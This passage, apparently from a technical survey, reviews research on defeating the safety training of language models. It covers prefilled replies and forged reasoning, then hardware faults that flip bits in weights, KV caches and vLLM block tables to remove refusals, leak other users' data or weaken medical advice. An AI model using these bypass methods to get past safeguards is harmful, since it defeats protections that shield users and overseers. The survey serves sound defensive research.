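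Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer builds the token sequence themselves, so they can prefill any reply and edit any reasoning without a provider's permission. They can also change the model's weights and activations, which a customer of a commercial service normally can't access.

A language model's state also depends on its KV cache, which operators save and reload to resume long conversations without processing all the text again. Editing the cache changes what the model retrieves from earlier tokens, and the effect lasts as long as the server keeps using the edited entries.

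Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes each token. Researchers change them to study how a model works or to steer its output. The server discards most activations after each step, but a change can persist in the token it helps to select and in the keys and values computed from the changed activations.

The weights, or parameters, are the numbers the model learned in training. Developers change them when they train a model further for a particular task. In a state machine description, tokens and cache entries belong to the state $q$, while the weights belong to the rule $\delta$ that determines what happens next. A changed weight can therefore affect every current and future conversation on that copy of the model until someone restores the weight. The owner can make all of these changes deliberately, and hardware faults can corrupt the same numbers without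 the owner's knowledge.

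## What does a prefilled opening do to a model, and why?

Most open-weight models that researchers have tested will answer harmful requests once someone else writes the start of the reply, though at least one commercial model almost never does. Most explanations of the effect start from refusal training, which changes how a model begins a reply much more than how it continues one.

### How often prefills work

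In *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) tested two early families of open-weight chat models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, on 485 harmful requests. According to an automatic judge, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to none of the requests without a prefill and to 66% with a prefill. The 13-billion-parameter version's rate with a prefill was 51%, so it seemed possible that larger models would be harder to attack.

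A much bigger study found no general advantage for larger models. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at the non-profit research institute FAR.AI published tests of 50 open-weight models from six developers. They used 179 clearly harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried each request with five versions of 23 kinds of opening, for a total of 115 attempts, and sent it another 115 times without a prefill for comparison.

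Two language models that specialise in detecting harmful text judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if both judges classified it as harmful and one of them rated it at least four out of five for helpfulness. The judges received only the reply, without the prefill, so the attacker's own words couldn't raise the score.

The study highlights six large recent models. On five of them, the most effective kind of opening succeeded on between 74% and over 90% of requests, and all the kinds together succeeded on nearly 100%. On the sixth, the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, the figures were about 32% and 75%.

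These figures are success rates for a persistent attacker. The rate for one kind of opening counts a request as a success if any of the five versions worked, and the combined rate does so if any of the 115 attempts worked. Repeated attempts also worked against some models without any prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests this way.

The comparison without prefills is therefore important, and so is the spread of model sizes. This table gives the share of requests that models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family answered at least once in 115 attempts:

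| Qwen3 model, by number of parameters | Without prefills | With prefills |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 74.9% | 91.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 60.3% | 93.3% |
| 4 billion | 31.8% | 92.2% |
| 8 billion | 41.9% | 95.0% |
| 14 billion | 40.2% | 96.1% |
| 30 billion | 23.5% | 89.9% |
| 32 billion | 65.9% | 97.8% |

Some of these models are three times as resistant as others without prefills, but prefills almost eliminate the differences. In a related family, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, the larger models were more vulnerable than the smaller ones.

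Reasoning gave OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models some protection. The larger model gave harmful answers to nearly 100% of the requests when it answered without reasoning first. When the researchers placed the prefill in its reasoning, the rate was 25%, even with every kind of opening available. In those tests, the model usually explained why it couldn't help and then refused.

Brůna and colleagues got a very different result from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In tests reported in September 2026, they sent three models the same 100 harmful requests under six conditions. One had no attack, and the other five used a prefilled opening, forged reasoning or both.

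| Model | No attack | Prefilled opening only | Highest rate in any condition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1% | 78–83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 19–56% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes started to comply. In one condition, 8% of its replies contained more than a sentence of harmful material before the model stopped. DeepSeek V4 Flash also stopped partway through complying in some replies, most often in the condition with the weakest opening, where it did so in 22% of replies.

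The 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 is not directly comparable with FAR.AI's figures, because Brůna and colleagues made one attempt per request in each condition, not 115. But one attempt was enough to get harmful answers from the other two models most of the time, so the gap between the three models is real. Its cause is less clear, because the researchers tested the models through the companies' own services. Google's extra safety filters for Gemini 3 are off by default, but customers can't turn off Anthropic's safety measures, so an outside test can't separate the effect of Anthropic's training from that of any other protection around the model.

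Brůna and colleagues conclude that developers can fix the problem, and note that Anthropic says it tests for susceptibility to prefills. Recent Claude models can also sometimes detect that they didn't write an opening, which may contribute to the result.

### What the success rates measure

A reply counts as a success in these tests if a judge considers it harmful, whether or not its instructions would work. Struppek and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct, because that would take sensitive expertise. They expect most of them to be correct, since the models are usually accurate on harmless questions. Their requests mostly call for general information, so the results don't show how well prefills work on difficult technical problems. Vega and colleagues found it much harder to get a good harmful answer than just any harmful answer. Some replies contained only very general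 information, and some may have been wrong.

Automatic judges can also miss harmful replies. One of Vega's team read the smaller Llama 2 model's replies and counted 91% as harmful, while the judge had counted 66%. The judge seemed to rely on apologetic phrases and overlook the harmful text around them. In the study by Brůna and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash was both the judge and one of the models tested. One of the researchers scored 100 replies by hand and agreed with the judge on 92, but those replies all came from one model in one condition.

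For reasoning models, the measured success rate depends heavily on whether the reasoning counts as part of the reply. Several of the models in FAR.AI's study wrote detailed harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues count these replies as successes because the harmful content was typically well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code. If a company showed its customers only the final answer, they would see a refusal.

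A prefill can also make a model less capable. The larger gpt-oss model normally scored 96% on a standard set of mathematics problems, but when it had to answer without reasoning, most kinds of prefill lowered its score by 10 to 54 percentage points. The Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing with most kinds of prefill. Struppek and colleagues note that many harmful requests depend on facts that a model can recall without much reasoning, so a large drop in mathematics may matter less to an attacker than it seems.

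They also compared prefilled replies with those of "uncensored" models, whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. Another language model judged which replies were clearer, deeper and more complete. It rated the prefilled replies better in 87% of cases for gpt-oss, but the uncensored models' replies better in 86% and 92% of cases for the two versions of Qwen3-Next. For someone who can run the model, prefilling therefore takes less work than editing the weights but sometimes produces worse replies.

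### Why refusal training stays near the start

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the base models that developers had trained them from. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no refusal training. At each position $k$ in a reply, the researchers measured how far the two models' predictions differed, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

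$$D_k = \sum_v P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the reply before position $k$, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. Suppose only two words are possible, a refusing one and a complying one. If the chat model gives the refusing word a 90% probability and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is about 1.76. If both models give it 50%, the divergence is zero.

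Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a prewritten harmful answer, and measured how much the chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's at each token of the answer. For both the Llama 2 and the Gemma models, the divergence was high at the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model predicted the rest much as the base model did. They call this shallow safety alignment.

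They then prefilled replies with the beginnings of those answers. The Llama 2 chat model refused almost every request without a prefill. It gave harmful answers to 42% of the requests with a five-token prefill, 52% with ten tokens and 57% with forty, so the first five tokens accounted for most of the effect.

A prefill can also reduce harmful answers. Without one, the Llama 2 base model answered 69% of the requests harmfully. Starting its reply with a refusal cut the rate to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording. For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%. A base model can already continue a refusal because it has seen many in ordinary text, so developers can make it look safe just by making it start refusing.

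A product of two probabilities explains why that is enough until someone uses a prefill. Let $h_1$ be the first token of a harmful answer and $h_{>1}$ the rest. The probability that the model writes the whole answer is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

If training reduces the probability of the first token, $h_1$, to 0.001, the whole answer has a probability below 0.001, even if the model would almost certainly finish the answer once it had begun. When an attacker supplies $h_1$ in a prefill, the factor of 0.001 drops out of the product, leaving only the probability of finishing the answer.

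Standard training does little to make a model less likely to finish a harmful reply once it has begun. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example replies for training don't naturally write one that starts to help with something harmful and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, another common method, developers reward or penalise replies that the model itself writes. A model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever writes a harmful opening, so it is hardly ever penalised for continuing one.

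*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Training adjusts a model's weights to make the next token of an example more likely. The push on that token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives it. A refusing first word with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets 99 times the push of a later word with a probability of 0.99. The later words of a refusal are easy to predict from the earlier ones, so training on them changes the model little.

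Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this result for two standard training methods, assuming that the base model becomes almost certain of each later word. Real models are less certain. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next word rose quickly after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. The researchers consider that high, since a sentence can usually continue in many ways. But at 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so the argument explains why models learn less from later words, but not why they learn almost nothing from them. The reasons Qi and colleagues give are still needed to explain that. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces shallow alignment to a training signal concentrated at the start of a reply that decays afterwards.

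Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text can redirect a reply even when it appears after a long refusal, so the weakness extends beyond the first few tokens. They attribute this to language models' general tendency to continue the existing text, which also keeps ordinary replies on topic and consistent in style. A prefill is the simplest way to exploit that tendency, because the attacker has to write only the start of the reply.

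Later work has found that alignment doesn't have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that changes the order of a model's training examples. Across three models, it suppressed unsafe tokens more strongly than standard training did, both at the start of a reply and later. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0 on the study's scale, compared with 3.3 under standard training. The models also resisted prefills better.

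*ShallowDefend* (2026) repeats the divergence measurement on a model trained to assess a conversation before making a decision. The effect of training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. This removes the weak point at the first token, but the reply still depends on the text before it. In the paper's experiments, overwriting the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe.

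### What happens inside the model

The evidence suggests that a model that complies after a prefill still detects that the request is harmful. Later tokens don't affect what a transformer computed for earlier ones, so the model's internal representation of the request is exactly the same with and without a prefill.

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested whether that representation contains a clear sign of harm. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using the model's activations at the end of the prompt. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, a short prefill reduced refusals from 100% to 3%. On the probe's scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), the harmful requests that the model now answered averaged 0.975, while harmless requests averaged 0.055. Results were similar in three other small models and in one with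 14 billion parameters.

The strength of the harm signal still seems to matter. When Kwon used a weaker prefill, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests. It was more likely to refuse those with higher harm scores, though the relationship was only moderate. This suggests that both the harm signal and the opening affect the reply, and that a strong opening usually outweighs the signal.

In work from November 2026, Yang and colleagues followed the competition token by token using the Jacobian lens, a method that translates a model's activations into the words they make more likely later on. At each position, they measured how strongly the activations pointed towards words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and towards words about harm, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They set the average for harmless conversations to zero.

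The refusal and harm signals were both high at the end of a harmful request and weakened as the model read the prefill. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had fallen to about the level of a harmless conversation. The harm signal stayed above that level and was still detectable while the model wrote its answer. Yang and colleagues call this pattern "refusal-state erosion". While the model was writing, the refusal signal was stronger in failed attacks than in successful ones.

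Longer prefills produced harmful answers more often. In tests of three open-weight models, each on three sets of requests, the models gave harmful answers to between 0% and 10% of requests without a prefill, between 54% and 89% with a short one, and between 83% and 94% with one of 500 tokens.

The model may still have information about the harm when these signals fade. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment that inserts the marker for the start of an assistant turn into the middle of a reply and reads the activations there. At these markers, harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart as the reply got longer. The activations at ordinary words gave a much weaker signal. Some of the apparent fading may therefore happen because the model doesn't use the information at ordinary words, not because it has lost it.

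Another reason for caution about measurements made along a prefill is that the activations at a position partly reflect the word at that position. A signal can therefore fall simply because the new words are about something else. In one of Kwon's measurements, a compliant opening lowered the harm reading at the start of the reply from 2.80 to 0.22, but an unrelated opening about a fun fact lowered it further, to −0.82.

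Interventions are better evidence because they test whether a signal affects the reply. When Yang and colleagues restored the refusal signal, most attacks failed, and they based their defence, J-Anchor, on this. When they instead pushed the activations in random directions, many attacks still succeeded on three of the four models. On the fourth, the random changes worked almost as well as restoring the refusal signal, so that model provides little evidence that the refusal signal in particular stopped the attacks.

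Kwon's most informative experiment concerns attention, the mechanism by which a transformer retrieves information from earlier tokens. When Kwon prevented the early part of the reply from attending to the prefill, refusals rose from 3% to 24%. When an equal amount of attention to other tokens was blocked instead, the refusal rate was 1%. Preventing the later part of the reply from attending to the prefill had almost no effect, so the prefill suppresses refusals mainly through its influence on the early part of the reply.

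Kwon then repeated the experiment on the base model, which has no refusal training for a prefill to defeat. The share of replies with harmful content fell from 64% to 25% when the model couldn't attend to the opening, and stayed at 64% in the comparison. A larger base model gave a similar result. This suggests that a prefill works mainly because language models continue the text in front of them, not because it switches off a safety mechanism. Refusal training affected what happened once the opening stopped influencing the reply. The chat model tended to go back to refusing, while the base model mostly produced worse text.

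These experiments used small models and identified refusals by a fixed list of phrases. Blocking attention restored only about a quarter of the refusals, so most of the effect must have other causes. Kwon found that another part of the network contributed in a similarly general way.

The content of a prefill matters more than its friendly tone, as we would expect if prefills work through ordinary continuation. When Kwon made the model start by agreeing to write a poem, it never produced harmful instructions, compared with 47% of the time for the usual opening. In FAR.AI's study, a general offer of help succeeded on about 20% of requests on average, while one that mentioned the topic succeeded on 47%.

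The same explanation fits a surprising result from Brůna and colleagues. Forged reasoning in favour of a harmful answer had almost no effect by itself, although it made prefilled openings more effective. The researchers think the forged reasoning did little alone because it ended at a natural break, which many different replies can follow, including a refusal.

### The opening as evidence

Probability theory offers another way to describe the effect. Language models learn from text by many kinds of writer, and the start of a text is evidence about who is writing. *PICLe* (2024) treats a language model as a weighted mixture of personas:

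$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\phi} P(\phi \mid x)\, P_{\phi}(y \mid x).$$

Each persona $\phi$ has its own way of continuing a text, and the prompt determines how much weight each one gets. Further text updates these weights according to Bayes' rule.

A made-up example shows how much a short opening can change. Suppose a model can behave as a refuser or as a complier. Given a harmful request, it behaves as a refuser with a probability of 0.99 and as a complier with a probability of 0.01. A refuser would start its reply with a certain compliant opening with a probability of 0.001, and a complier with a probability of 0.9. After that opening, the probability of a complier is

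$$P(\text{complier} \mid \text{opening}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.001} = \frac{0.009}{0.00999} \approx 0.90.$$

The refuser started out 99 times as likely as the complier, but the complier is 900 times as likely to write this opening. An attacker who prefills the opening therefore gets the complier's continuation nine times out of ten, even though the model would write that opening on its own in only about 1% of its replies.

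The numbers are illustrative, but the example matches several of the experimental results. An attacker who sent the same request 115 times without a prefill would have about a 69% chance of meeting the complier at least once, if the replies were independent. This is consistent with FAR.AI's study, in which some models complied after repetition alone. The example also suggests that a model would be more robust if the refuser sometimes began with the compliant opening and then changed course. If this happened 10% of the time, the opening would be much weaker evidence, and the probability of a complier would be only about 8%.

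Some research supports this account for personas in general. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the same kind of update to describe how a language model takes on a persona as examples of it accumulate in the prompt. Its formula gives the examples less weight than ideal Bayesian updating would.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measures how improbable text written in character is to a model whose prompt doesn't mention the character. The opening tokens are very improbable, but over several dozen tokens the text becomes almost as predictable as it is to a model that was told about the character. The paper speculates that the model shifts from its usual assistant persona to the character. This change is slower than the one Qi and colleagues measured, where five tokens produced most of the effect. But a compliant answer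 to a dangerous request may be much stronger evidence about its writer than a few words of ordinary prose.

The account is useful mainly because it identifies a mistake in the model's reasoning. It doesn't imply that a model contains separate agents, and it is hard to test against the simpler idea that models continue the text they are given, since both predict compliance after a compliant opening.

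*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a closely related mistake. In its example game, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. A model learns to predict the game by watching an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model correctly learns that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens.

Now the model plays by itself, without being told where the prize is, and picks a box at random. Because it has learned that the chosen box always contains the prize, it assigns a probability of one to having won, although its real chance is one half. The model treats its own action as evidence about the world, which Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

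The expert's choice was good evidence because it depended on where the prize was, and the model's choice doesn't. The solution is to treat the model's action as an intervention, written $\text{do}(a)$, which tells it nothing about the hidden cause. With $\theta$ for the location of the prize and $a$ for the chosen box,

$$P(\theta \mid a) = \frac{P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\,P(a \mid \theta')}, \qquad P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a)) = P(\theta).$$

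The formula on the left makes the model certain. The one on the right leaves the probability at one half, where it should be.

In a prefill attack, the persona corresponds to the location of the prize, and the opening corresponds to the chosen box. In ordinary text, how a reply begins depends on who is writing it. In an attack, the opening is compliant because the attacker chose it, so it is no evidence that the model is a complier. The probability in the example should therefore stay at 0.01 instead of rising to 0.90.

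This goes beyond what Ortega and colleagues claim, because they discuss actions that a model takes itself and treat data from outside as ordinary evidence. A prefill comes from outside but occupies the place of the model's own action. A model writing its own replies would delude itself with this opening about once in a hundred replies, but an attacker can make it happen every time.

Even if the update were corrected, the model would still have to predict how a refuser continues after a compliant opening, and standard training contains almost no examples of that. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that this kind of delusion disappears if developers retrain a model on the correct behaviour, which takes much less data than the original training. For prefills, the retraining data would be replies that begin to comply and then refuse, which people don't naturally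 write.

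## What happens when hardware faults hit a running language model?

Researchers have tested what happens when hardware faults corrupt a language model's weights, its cached keys and values, and the tables a serving system uses to find them. In many studies, they flipped bits in software, assuming that an attacker could cause the same errors physically. Those results show how much damage a fault could do, but not how easily an attacker could cause one.

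### Faults in the weights

Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *PRISONBREAK*, that flipping a handful of bits can remove a model's refusals. They tested ten open-weight models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 159 harmful requests. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 9% of the requests before the attack and 90% after it. The attack flipped 5 to 25 bits in each model and lowered average accuracy on general tests by only 2.3 percentage points. Larger models were no harder to attack.

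These figures assume that the attacker can flip any bit in memory. The Rowhammer attacks of the time could flip very few bits on a real NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, but Coalson and colleagues used two vulnerable locations in the card's memory to make five models give harmful answers to between 69% and 91% of requests.

An agreeable opening wasn't enough to make an attack succeed. In early trials, some damaged models started with "Sure" and then refused, or repeated the word over and over.

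The attack normally requires knowledge of the model's weights, but bit flips chosen for one model sometimes worked on a closely related one. When two models differed only in the last stage of their training, flips chosen for the first produced harmful answers to 70% of requests on the second, compared with 87% for flips chosen for the second. Between two models of different sizes from the same family, the rate was 16%.

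In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used electromagnetic pulses instead of Rowhammer to attack two small NVIDIA computers designed for robots and similar devices, the Jetson Orin Nano and the Jetson AGX Thor. Each ran versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 with about a billion parameters. They assumed an attacker who can open the device and remove its heatsink, but has no account on it and can send the model only ordinary requests.

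The device copies the weights from disk into memory when it loads the model, then reads them from memory for every reply. It encrypts this memory but doesn't check whether the contents have changed. If a pulse disturbs even one encrypted bit, at least 16 bytes decrypt to random values.

Random values might be expected to ruin a model, but the way the Thor stored the weights could turn them into a clean deletion. To save space, it rounded each weight $w$ to a short code $c$ and kept one scale $s$ for a whole component of the model, so that

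$$w \approx s \times c.$$

The device calculated the scale from the weights as it loaded them. If a pulse corrupts a few weights at that moment, one of them may become extremely large, and the scale increases with it. In the undamaged Gemma model, the scales were below 0.001. After most of the successful pulses, the damaged scale was above $10^{22}$. Ordinary weights are so small by comparison that they round to zero. The component then stops contributing to the model's output, which Horvath and colleagues call a wipe.

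They tested the damaged models on 100 harmful requests and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about many subjects. The table gives the wipe with the best trade-off for each model, as judged by a DeepSeek model:

| Model | Refusals out of 100 | Unsafe answers out of 100 | MMLU score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2, undamaged | 98 | 2 | 47% |
| Llama 3.2, after one wipe | 23–35 | 32–38 | 46% |
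| Gemma 3, undamaged | 93 | 5 | 39% |
| Gemma 3, after one wipe | 47 | 50 | 39% |

Llama's results are ranges because the same wipe produced one of three sets of answers, depending on how the device had started up. A second judge counted somewhat more refusals after the wipes, 34 to 45 for Llama and 52 for Gemma.

The drop in refusals overstates what an attacker gains, especially on Llama, where many of the remaining answers were vague, off-topic or garbled. Other wipes damaged the model more. One cut Gemma's refusals to 32 but lowered its MMLU score to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

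Horvath and colleagues then deleted the same components in software for comparison. For 11 of 12 Gemma wipes, the physically damaged model and the edited one gave identical answers to at least 98 of the 100 requests. In the other wipe, the damaged scale was much smaller. An attacker can therefore predict what a wipe would do to an open-weight model by testing deletions on their own copy. If the model is secret, they would have to experiment on the device itself, which the researchers didn't try.

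The outcome also depends on the model's design. When the Thor kept the weights in a format without a shared scale, every fault that corrupted Llama's weights damaged the whole model. On Gemma, 70% of such faults produced a clean wipe. Gemma has an extra step that rescales each component's output and turns an overflowing output into zero.

### Transient and persistent faults

A wipe is a persistent fault, which lasts until someone reloads the model from disk or restarts the device. Serving systems such as vLLM don't recheck the weights after loading them into memory.

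A transient fault affects only one run of the model. To cause these, Horvath and colleagues sent pulses while the model was processing a request. They repeated each request up to 50 times and counted how many of the 100 requests received an unsafe answer at least once:

| Model and device | Within 15 attempts | Within 50 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 on the Orin | 40% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 on the Orin | 39% | 53% |
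| Llama 3.2 on the Thor | 15% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 on the Thor | 28% | 40% |

Horvath and colleagues made the models always choose the most likely token, so random sampling didn't cause the differences between attempts. Repetition alone therefore can't explain these results, though it could partly explain those in FAR.AI's tests of prefills. The lower rates on the Thor may partly reflect overheating, which made the device's speed vary and the pulses harder to time.

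Even a transient fault can affect a whole reply, because the KV cache preserves its effects. Horvath and colleagues demonstrated this in a software simulation that corrupted Llama's weights only during prompt processing. The corruption caused an overflow, and the model's upper layers stored zeros as the keys and values for the prompt. The weights were correct again when the model wrote its answer, but the upper layers' cache held no information about the request.

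The first token of the damaged reply was an exclamation mark. When the researchers put the same zeros into the cache of an undamaged model and forced its reply to start with an exclamation mark, it gave the same answers as the damaged model to all 100 requests. In state-machine terms, the fault briefly changed the transition rule, but its effect on the state lasted for the rest of the reply.

Most random faults are much less useful to an attacker. Another simulation replaced 16 bytes at random places in the weights. In a format without scales, 3% of these faults added ten or more unsafe answers per hundred requests on Llama, and 13% to 14% did on Gemma.

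### The robot arm

Horvath and colleagues also tested SmolVLA, a small open model that controls a robot arm. It reads camera images and an instruction, then plans the arm's next 50 movement steps. The arm's task was to pick up a red cube and put it in a box. The researchers aimed pulses only at the computer running the model, not at the cameras or the arm. After each pulse, they compared the model's plan with the one it would have made without a fault.

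Most pulses during operation had little or no effect. Of those aimed at the stage in which the model processes the images and the instruction, 16% produced invalid numbers, which the robot's software can detect. Another 4% produced an ordinary-looking plan that differed from the correct one by at least 10 degrees in at least one joint, and 0.3% produced an erratic plan.

The rare large errors were dangerous. Some plans differed from the correct one by 119 to 359 degrees. The arm carried them out in less than a second, then returned to normal within about two seconds. In one recording, the arm rears up and lunges towards a hand reaching into the box.

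Persistent faults were worse. The researchers sent a pulse during each of 163 model loads and corrupted the weights in 17% of them. Of the corrupted models, 59% produced invalid numbers and 33% produced erratic plans, with changes of 106 to 192 degrees. An erratic model can keep causing dangerous movements until someone shuts the robot down.

The standard software stops the robot when a plan contains invalid numbers. For most of the tests, Horvath and colleagues changed the software to discard the invalid plan and continue with the previous one, so an unmodified robot would have stopped more often. The attacker also had no control over where the arm went, so the results show that a fault can make a robot dangerous, but not that an attacker can steer it. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA on 9 October 2026, and the company acknowledged the report ten days later.

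### Faults in cached state

The first studies of deliberate changes to the KV cache made them in software and assumed that the attacker could write to it. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, added noise to cached keys, set them to zero or rotated them. A model decides how much to draw on an earlier token by comparing its current query $q$ with that token's key $k$. The score is $q \cdot k / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the two lists of numbers. If an error $\delta$ changes the key, the score changes by at most

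$$\frac{|q \cdot \delta|}{\sqrt{d}} \le \frac{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

A small error in one key can therefore have only a limited direct effect on that score. In the experiments, mild changes often made no difference, but strong ones could severely reduce performance. On a test of finding answers to questions in a passage, performance fell from 77.4 to 7.2 out of 100. Accuracy at judging whether a text was positive or negative fell much less, by about 23%. The models tested, which included GPT-2 and Llama 2, were already old at the time.

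Random damage makes a model less accurate, but replacing part of the cache with meaningful content can change what the model writes about. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) asked four Qwen3 models to explain how to make espresso. Partway through each answer, they overwrote part of the cache with keys and values from a text about the life cycle of a star.

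The topic changed in 64 of 324 tests, and only when the researchers overwrote every layer of the cache for the chosen tokens. Sometimes it changed immediately, and sometimes only after hundreds more tokens about coffee. In other tests the model fell into repetition. Some models wrote at length about stars but still ended with a summary table about coffee, perhaps because the untouched part of the cache preserved the original plan. The study used only one pair of topics, so we can't tell from it how often this would work in general.

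Both studies gave the attacker far more access than a single hardware fault would. *CacheTrap* (2025) describes an attack in which flipping one bit in the KV cache triggers behaviour the attacker has chosen. Without the flip, the model behaves normally. Later papers differ on what its hardware test showed. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) says that *CacheTrap* confirmed the attack with a real bit flip on an A6000, but only in the short-lived cache of one request. Wang and colleagues describe the hardware test as a separate repetition of an earlier bit-flip test.

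A fault in vLLM's prefix cache could affect many more people, because a single copy of the keys and values for a company's system prompt may serve all its customers. An earlier study, *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026), flipped single bits in such a copy in software. Each cached number has 16 bits, and flips at 13 of the 16 positions changed replies but almost always left them coherent. Only requests that used the shared prompt were affected, and the effect didn't fade over the next 100 requests.

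A changed reply may still be correct, so Yamamoto and Matsuura next measured how often a flip turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This table gives the results for one of the bit positions they tested on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Programming problems | 13% | 0.3% | 2% |
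| Multiple-choice questions | 64% | 3.8% | 6% |
| Trivia questions | 0.5% | 0.3% | 59% |

Most changes to the programs were harmless, perhaps because there are many correct ways to write a program. A trivia answer is only a few words long, so a change is much more likely to make it wrong. Nearly all the damaged answers were to questions that the model sometimes got wrong without a fault, so a reader would have trouble telling them from ordinary mistakes.

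The flips rarely made the model break a rule in the system text. Yamamoto and Matsuura told the model not to give medical advice and sent it borderline questions. In 12 of 2,670 tests, it declined as instructed but then made a medical claim, for example by linking a stiff neck to the user's pillow. All 12 cases involved the same two questions.

Nobody has yet carried out this attack with a physical fault. An attacker would have to detect that the shared text is in the cache, flip a suitable bit and make the flip occur in the long-lived copy. According to Yamamoto and Matsuura, other researchers have demonstrated the first step and, for some bits, the second, but not the third. In April 2026, the pair reported the weakness to vLLM's maintainers, who declined the report because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

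### Faults in the bookkeeping

A serving system also has to track where each part of the cache is stored. vLLM typically divides the cache into blocks of 16 tokens and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which request. In *BlockJack*, Wang and colleagues showed that one wrong number in this table can make a request read another user's block, even though the weights, prompts and cached values are all intact. This resembles the error in Dullien's linked-list program, where a changed address made the program read the wrong memory cells.

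The consequences depend on whose entry the fault changes. If the fault changes the attacker's entry, the attacker's reply may reveal something from the victim's request. In one example, the attacker asked about flu and received advice about Stage 2 lung cancer, which was the victim's diagnosis. Wang and colleagues obtained similar leaks from all seven models they tested, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters.

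If the fault changes the victim's entry, the model may answer the victim's question using the attacker's text. In another example, the victim reported crushing chest pain, numbness in the left arm and cold sweats, while the attacker reported mild chest pain and blamed it on food and stress. The model told the victim to seek medical help immediately when there was no fault, but with the fault it suggested food and stress as possible causes and did not treat the case as urgent.

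Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens by building 248 medical scenarios from messages that patients had sent to an online service. They emulated the faults in software and had five other language models judge the replies. Depending on the model and the judge, between 5.2% and 41.1% of replies recommended less urgent care than before while still seeming to fit the victim's question.

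Much of that range comes from disagreement between the judges. For the smallest Llama model, one judge put the rate at 5.2% and another at 31.9%. All five judges found some harmful changes in every model, so the effect is real, but its size is uncertain. Most of the harmful answers lowered the urgency by one level on a four-level scale, such as from emergency to urgent.

The attack worked best when the attacker and the victim asked about the same complaint. When their complaints differed, the model recommended less urgent care about as often, but its answers fitted the victim's question less well. The attack would therefore be harder to notice on a specialised service, such as a chatbot for heart symptoms.

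Wang and colleagues also tested the attack with real Rowhammer flips on a desktop computer running a small Llama model on its main processor. They made 20 attempts of up to 90 minutes each. The attack exposed the victim's information in 3 of 10 attempts and altered the victim's answer in 8 of the other 10.

To make these tests easier, the researchers used privileged software to place the table in vulnerable memory and paused the model while they caused the flips. Without that software, they placed the table successfully in 36 of 302 attempts and had to restart the server after each failure. The attacker also has to predict which block the victim's text will occupy. This is feasible on a newly started server, but on one that has already used all its blocks, the attack may reach the wrong person's text or have no useful effect.

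Wang and colleagues reported the problem to vLLM on 15 September 2026. The vLLM team confirmed it as a vulnerability a week later and proposed a patch.

### What the attacker needs

All the attacks that use real faults require physical access to the device or a program running on the same hardware as the model:

| Study | Test with real faults | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
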